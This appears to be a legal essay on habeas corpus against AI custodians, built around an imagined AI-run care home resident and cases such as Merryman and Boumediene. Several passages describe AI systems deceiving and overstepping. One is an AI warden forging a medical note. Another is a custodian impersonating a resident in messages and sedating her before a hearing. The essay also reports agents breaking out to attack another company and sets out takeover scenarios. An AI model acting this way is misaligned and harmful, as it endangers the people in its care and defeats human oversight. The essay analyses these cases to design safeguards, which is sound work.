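Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*). The systems covered include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and health services. The article does not give people a right to a new decision.

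Wendehorst and Dorffner read the right as broader than article 22 of the GDPR, since it can apply even when a human made the final decision. In their view, it is enough that the system was used in a way that could substantially influence the outcome. Wendehorst had called for a right of this kind before the Act existed, so her broad reading is unsurprising, but the wording supports it.

The starting date is less clear. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. It left article 86 unchanged, so that article has the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. But the EU also postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so an authority could argue that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use article 86. A claimant could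 reply that the article refers directly to a list in the Act's third annex, which already names the systems.

The authority has a stronger argument in article 111, under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts almost every benefits system in use today, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is also doubtful whether a fixed formula like Idaho's counts as an AI system. Someone in Europe who wants an explanation now would do better to start with the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind.

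### Whether reviewers only approve the output

A common objection to human review is that the reviewer will just approve the software's output. People tend to trust a machine's answer, which is called automation bias, and agreeing is quicker than redoing the assessment. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that article 22 is commonly read as not covering a decision if a human examined the individual case, even if this bias affected the result.

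Idaho provides some evidence against the objection. The department once had staff review the tool's figures, a step it later abolished, and they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials always defer to software. It does not show that 62 per cent of all budgets were too low, because people with enough money had little reason to seek a review, and it does not prove that every increase was correct.

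The two cases better support a different worry, that the rules stop reviewers from disagreeing. Idaho's hearing officers could not alter a budget however wrong they thought it was. A federal Medicaid official told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, so a nurse who saw that someone needed more help could not have added hours.

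The reason for that restriction was that two nurses can give different hours of care to people with the same needs, while a formula gives the same hours for the same answers. But it also repeats any mistake for everyone who gives those answers. A state could start from the formula and let reviewers depart from it for written reasons, which would make inconsistent reviewers easier to spot. The state would also have to pay for the extra hours they approve.

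## What standing and appeal people would need against an AI custodian

In Idaho and Arkansas, software decided how much care people received, but not where they could go. An AI custodian would control both. None of the animals, patients or benefit claimants who went to court had an AI custodian, so we have to infer from their cases what standing and appeal people would need against one.

### From a zookeeper to a prison warden

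The physicist Max Tegmark imagined several such custodians in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark helped to found. Two of these sketches of a distant future raise different legal problems. In one, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive who "feel treated like zoo animals and lament their fate". They know whom to sue but have no way to make the AI obey a court. In another, a "protector god" makes people happy and hides so well that many doubt it exists. They would never think of suing because they don't know they have a custodian.

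A mild version of the protector problem already exists. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, notes that people who don't know AI was involved in a decision have little reason to raise its role on appeal. It found no AI-specific right to challenge a state's AI-enabled decision in any of the in-force official documents it examined, though ordinary appeals remain open. A North Carolina document tells state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but denies those people any right to enforce that duty.

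Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could end up in AI custody without any sudden takeover. At present humans interpret and enforce the law, and guards and officials can refuse an order. If AI systems take over that work, the state depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. Its rules may also become too complex for anyone to use without an AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues also expect such a state to bring real benefits, including less crime and better public services. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A reader who shares those doubts may still want a remedy for people held in a single AI-run prison or care home.

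The closest example to a habeas case is in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It imagines a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. His lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, which is too late. He could sue a human warden for damages under a federal civil rights statute, but he can't sue an AI warden because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff are not liable, since the AI system deceived them, and the paper assumes that the state has immunity.

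The example depends on that last assumption, and it concerns money paid after the harm rather than release from custody. It still shows an obstacle that was absent from the animal suits, where only the captive lacked legal personhood: an AI custodian is not a legal person. Judges enforce habeas corpus by fining or jailing a custodian who disobeys. They can do neither to software, so the order would have to name a company or an official with the power to release the person.

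*Habeas Ex Machina*, a blog post, is further from bodily custody than other work. It describes an imaginary habeas petition in the name of a woman's statistical double, a set of predictions about her that has raised her insurance premiums and led to intrusive screenings at airports.

### A resident who wants to leave

Suppose Ruth, who is 74 and recovering from a stroke, lives in a residence that a company owns and an AI system runs. The system controls the doors, handles calls and messages, dispenses medicines and keeps the records. Ruth wants to move in with her brother Daniel. The system predicts that she would fall or forget her tablets, so it keeps the outer door locked. The people at the company don't wish her harm, but none of them has looked at her case.

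She has a strong claim under existing law because she is an adult human and judges in many places can issue habeas corpus against private custodians. Her difficulties come from what the system controls between her and the judge. The needs in this table are inferences from the animal cases and the cases about wards, patients and care budgets.

| What Ruth needs | How her claim fails without it |
|---|---|
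| A status the system cannot alter | It records her as a voluntary resident, and the judge finds no detention to review |
| A channel it cannot close | Her message reaches nobody, so there is no petition |
| An outsider who may sue | Daniel notices her silence, but the court turns him away |
| The burden of proof on the custodian | She must prove she would be safe outside, which she cannot do from inside |
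| Evidence it does not control | The judge sees only the system's account of her |
| A ban on moving her meanwhile | By the hearing she is in another state and has to start again |
| A judge independent of it | The court's own software repeats the system's assessment |
| Somewhere to go | She wins but stays, because her care and medicines are all in the residence |
| Repeated review | A sound decision in March still holds her in November, when she has recovered |
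| An appeal | One judge's mistake about the law decides the matter for good |

### Bringing the case

Ruth is legally a person, but a court could still find that she is not detained, as the House of Lords found for HL, an informal patient. The AI custodian writes Ruth's file, and it could enter "content" every morning because she ate her breakfast. Since the UK Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, courts could use such entries to help decide whether a British resident without legal capacity is deprived of her liberty at all. A simple rule would prevent this by letting anyone who cannot open the door ask for a review, in which a judge would decide whether she had consented to stay.

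Daniel would notice if the system blocked Ruth's calls, but a capable system could isolate her less obviously by answering his messages in her style and telling him she was settling in. Any channel that runs through the system is therefore doubtful. The safest channel is a person who visits at fixed times, talks to her in private and can open the door without the system's help. The visitor would usually find nothing wrong, and every visit would cost money, but the visitor could also tell residents what is making decisions about them and how to complain.

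Daniel would probably meet the American federal test for a next friend, since a locked door keeps Ruth from coming to court and he knows her well. He might also want her savings. The judge doesn't have to settle his motives first, because the court could respond to his petition by sending someone to ask Ruth whether she wants to leave. If she says no in private and understands the question, the case can end there. Residents without a brother like Daniel would need a public body that can sue for them. That body should be able to sue without the custodian's agreement, whereas wards such as Shtukaturov needed their guardians' agreement.

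### The hearing

The company will probably offer a prediction, for example that Ruth has a one-in-four chance of a serious fall within a year if she moves. She cannot disprove it without moving. If the custodian bears the burden of proof, the company has to show that this risk justifies a locked door and that a visiting nurse would not be enough. A named human should also have to check the company's answer and swear to it, because custodians in New York answer under oath and nobody can prosecute software for perjury.

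The system shapes the evidence both by writing the records and by dispensing the medicines that affect Ruth's behaviour. If it raises her sedative dose on the morning of the hearing, she will seem confused, and the record will accurately describe her confusion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that anyone who reviews an AI decision should have irrevocable access to the record. That access is necessary, but it gives the judge only a full copy of the custodian's own account. Ruth also needs an outside doctor, a blood test and a dispensing log kept by a separate pharmacy.

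The judge should also be careful with the system's explanation of why it locked the door. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses software that explains official decisions to claimants. It concedes that human officials' reasoning is also hard to see into, but argues that the software's explanation must give the actual reasons and not a later justification meant to discourage appeals. A log from the time of the decision is therefore better evidence than a fluent account the system writes for the hearing.

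Billy and Tina were in Tulsa before a California judge could act, and a company with homes in several states could move Ruth just as quickly. It could also change her custodian without moving her, by handing control of the doors to another firm's system abroad. An order to keep things as they are should forbid both, except in an emergency such as a fire. A captive who can use habeas corpus can still end up with a custodian over whom the court has no power. According to The Nation's *Supreme Court Deals Death Blow to Gitmo*, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that American citizens held by the US military in Iraq could use habeas corpus but could not have a judge review their transfer to Iraqi custody.

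Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans who review AI decisions will rely on more AI. A busy judge might ask software to summarise Ruth's file. If the same firm built the summariser and the residence's system, or the two systems were trained on much the same data, the summary may repeat the mistake Ruth is complaining about. The judge can still use software, but she should hear from Ruth directly and read the main evidence herself.

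### After the ruling

An order to release Ruth is of little use if she has nowhere to sleep and no medication. The judge should be able to make the company hand over her prescriptions and keep caring for her until Daniel's flat is ready. If judges refused to order transfers, as DiFiore did in Happy's case, the frail people who depended most on their custodian would find it hardest to leave.

The custodian may change as well as the resident, because a software update can make the system more cautious overnight. A major update should therefore trigger a new review, even if the next scheduled one is months away. For the reverse case, in which humans confine an AI system that the law treats as a person, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests reviews at regular intervals, a right to challenge them in court and, if there is a trial, an agent to represent the system. A human resident should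 have at least these protections.

Appeals matter more than usual here because one system may run hundreds of residences. If a judge wrongly rules that software cannot detain anybody, the mistake may affect thousands of people. The company must be able to appeal too, so the law should settle where Ruth lives during an appeal. Happy's case took more than two years to get from the trial judge's ruling to the final one. Ruth should probably live with Daniel unless the judge finds an immediate danger to her life.

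### A force too strong for the court

All of this assumes that the custodian obeys court orders. John Merryman had most of what Ruth needs but stayed in prison. The Maryland State Archives describe a letter of 27 April 1861, in the first weeks of the American Civil War, in which President Lincoln authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus. At about two in the morning on 25 May, soldiers took Merryman from his bed in Maryland and locked him in Fort McHenry, outside Baltimore. They accused him of treason and of being an officer in an armed company hostile to the government.

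According to the report of *Ex parte Merryman*, a case in the Circuit Court for the District of Maryland, Merryman could see his lawyers and his brother-in-law while held at the fort. One of the lawyers, George Williams, asked the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, for the papers authorising the arrest, but Cadwalader refused to let him read them. Williams swore to the habeas corpus petition in Merryman's place. On 26 May Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, ordered Cadwalader to bring Merryman to a Baltimore courtroom at eleven the next morning.

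Cadwalader instead sent a colonel with a letter saying that the president had authorised him to suspend the writ, that any errors "should be on the side of the safety of the country", and that he wanted a postponement until he had instructions. Taney ordered Cadwalader's arrest for contempt. On 28 May a US marshal went to the fort to carry out the order, sent in his name at the outer gate, and was told there was no answer. Taney said the marshal could lawfully gather a force of citizens to seize the general, but excused him from trying because the fort was much stronger.

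Taney ruled that only Congress can suspend habeas corpus and that Merryman was entitled to go free. He wrote that his power had met "a force too strong for me to overcome", and sent the record to Lincoln, whose constitutional duty was to see that the laws were carried out. The administration ignored the opinion, according to an Oxford University Press case introduction.

Merryman had an undisputed status, a way to reach his lawyers, someone to swear for him and a judge who was ready to rule within days. All he lacked was the force to carry out the ruling. The case also counts against relying too much on humans inside the institution. Human guards can refuse an order, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, but none of those at Fort McHenry refused the general's.

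### A review that the custodian controls

A powerful custodian can also set up its own review and argue that this makes court review unnecessary. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military held captured foreigners at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, and Defense Department tribunals decided whether each was an enemy combatant. Congress then barred these prisoners from seeking habeas corpus and let one appeals court review the tribunals' decisions, mainly for whether they had followed the Defense Secretary's own rules.

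In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), five of the nine justices held that this was not an adequate substitute. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for them, rejected the government's claim that it could avoid the Constitution by holding people at a base where Cuba was formally sovereign. If the government could "switch the Constitution on or off at will", he reasoned, it would decide what the law is. Nor did the label "enemy combatant" stop a prisoner from asking for the writ. Kennedy declined to give a full list of what a substitute needs, but he required at least this much for people whom no court had tried:

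- The prisoner has a meaningful chance to show that the custodian has misread or misapplied the law.
- The court can correct factual errors and judge whether the custodian's evidence is sufficient.
- The court can consider helpful evidence that was missing from the earlier proceedings.
- The court can order a conditional release, though release need not be the only remedy.

The tribunals fell well short because a prisoner had no lawyer, might not know the most important allegations, and faced a presumption in favour of the government's evidence. Mohamed Nechla asked his tribunal to contact his employer, who he said would confirm that he had no link to al-Qaeda. The tribunal agreed that the testimony was relevant but found that the employer was not reasonably available. Nechla's lawyers later found that the employer was available, but the appeals court had no power to hear his testimony. A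 prisoner with new evidence could only ask a Defense Department official to convene another tribunal, and nobody could challenge a refusal. For AI decisions, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends instead that a provider should have no discretion over whether a reviewer can take a case.

Ruth's company might offer such a review, with a second AI system checking whether the first followed the company's care policy. This would help catch mistakes, but it would fail Kennedy's test if the review could not question the policy, hear Daniel or order a release. The ruling concerns what the government may do to habeas corpus, so it would not bind a private residence, but it is a good standard for a legislature deciding whether an in-house review can replace a judge.

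Kennedy also said that courts should normally give the authorities a reasonable time to work out whom they are holding, but some of these prisoners had already waited six years. For Ruth, a reasonable time might be the night or two it takes for an outside doctor to come.

The Guantánamo prisoners won a hearing, but that did not guarantee their release. The journalist Andy Worthington, a critic of the prison, reports that judges approved 38 of them for release before an appeals court severely weakened the remedy. Lakhdar Boumediene, whose name is on the case, could leave because France accepted him, according to Oxford University Press. The government did take part in the hearings, unlike Cadwalader.

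### Making an AI custodian obey

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI custodians to be designed to obey the law. They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents and bar any agent that does not reliably follow the law from certain government jobs. They think an order addressed only to the agent's owner changes little, because an agent that is merely loyal will look for ways to serve the owner without getting the owner caught. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines whether an AI can bear legal duties without being a legal person.

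The proposal would help the prisoner who lost his medicine, because forging a doctor's note to withhold treatment is plainly illegal. Merryman's case is harder. Cadwalader claimed to be acting lawfully, on the president's authority, and the dispute was over who decides what the law allows. An AI custodian that knew the law well could conclude that the judge had made a mistake, and it might be right. The custodian would therefore have to obey a genuine court order even if it considered the order wrong, and leave the argument to an appeal. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a genuine order, or anyone could use a forged one to get all the residents released.

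If the custodian doesn't obey, somebody has to be able to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. It also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational and economic harms, while physical harms and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The percentages are rough because two language models coded the incidents. The distinction matters for Ruth because a court order gives someone the authority to override the system but doesn't provide a physical way to open the door.

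Switching the system off could also hurt people, since it dispenses everyone's medicines. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone may stop at once, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. A residence is more like the plant, so it would need doors that staff can open by hand, medicine charts on paper and people who know how to take over. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep every point where someone can halt an AI agent in working order, and to have backups that do not rely on AI.

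Another approach is to give the custodian a reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems with their own goals to compete strategically with humans, and they propose legal rights for AIs to reduce the danger. This could help a court, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose by defying an order. But an AI with enough property to care about a fine might also be able to pay it and keep the person confined.

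### Objections

An adult who understands a risk is usually free to take it, so an AI custodian is not entitled to lock Ruth in just because it knows more about her safety. It may well judge her welfare better than a tired judge or an anxious brother, since it has watched her every day and can compare her with thousands of other stroke patients. Outside review will sometimes release a person who then has the fall the system predicted. The case for deferring to the system is better when a resident can no longer understand the choice. Even then, a system with a good prediction should be able to defend it to someone who can check it. HL's psychiatrist acted in good faith, but the finding that HL did not need to be in hospital still had to come from an outside report.

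The animal cases are still a useful guide for humans, even though humans are already legal persons and can testify. For a capable adult, those differences remove the biggest problem the animal cases raised, which is why the table has no entry for personhood, but the other problems remain. HL was a person and still lost in England's courts. Ruth can testify only if she reaches a courtroom with a clear head, and the company may argue that her wish to leave is a symptom of the stroke. Residents who cannot speak are in much the same factual position as Happy, because other people have to infer what they want from their behavior, and the custodian holds most of the observations.

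The last objection is that courts need power over the custodian, so these protections would fail exactly where people most needed them. That is true of Tegmark's zookeeper, against which no set of procedures would help. Most AI custodians would be much weaker, because they would belong to companies that need electricity, staff and a licence. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the order but withdrew both models from everyone, because it could not sort its users by nationality. But the following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, and a judge in that position would not know whom to name in the writ.

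A ruling can also be useful when the custodian resists it. Taney could not enforce his writ, but he used his opinion to tell the president and the public that the detention was unlawful. With an order for Ruth's release, a locksmith, technician or police officer would know that they could lawfully open the door. That works only if a person can still open it by hand, so legislators would have to require hand-operated doors and outside visitors before the residence gets its licence.
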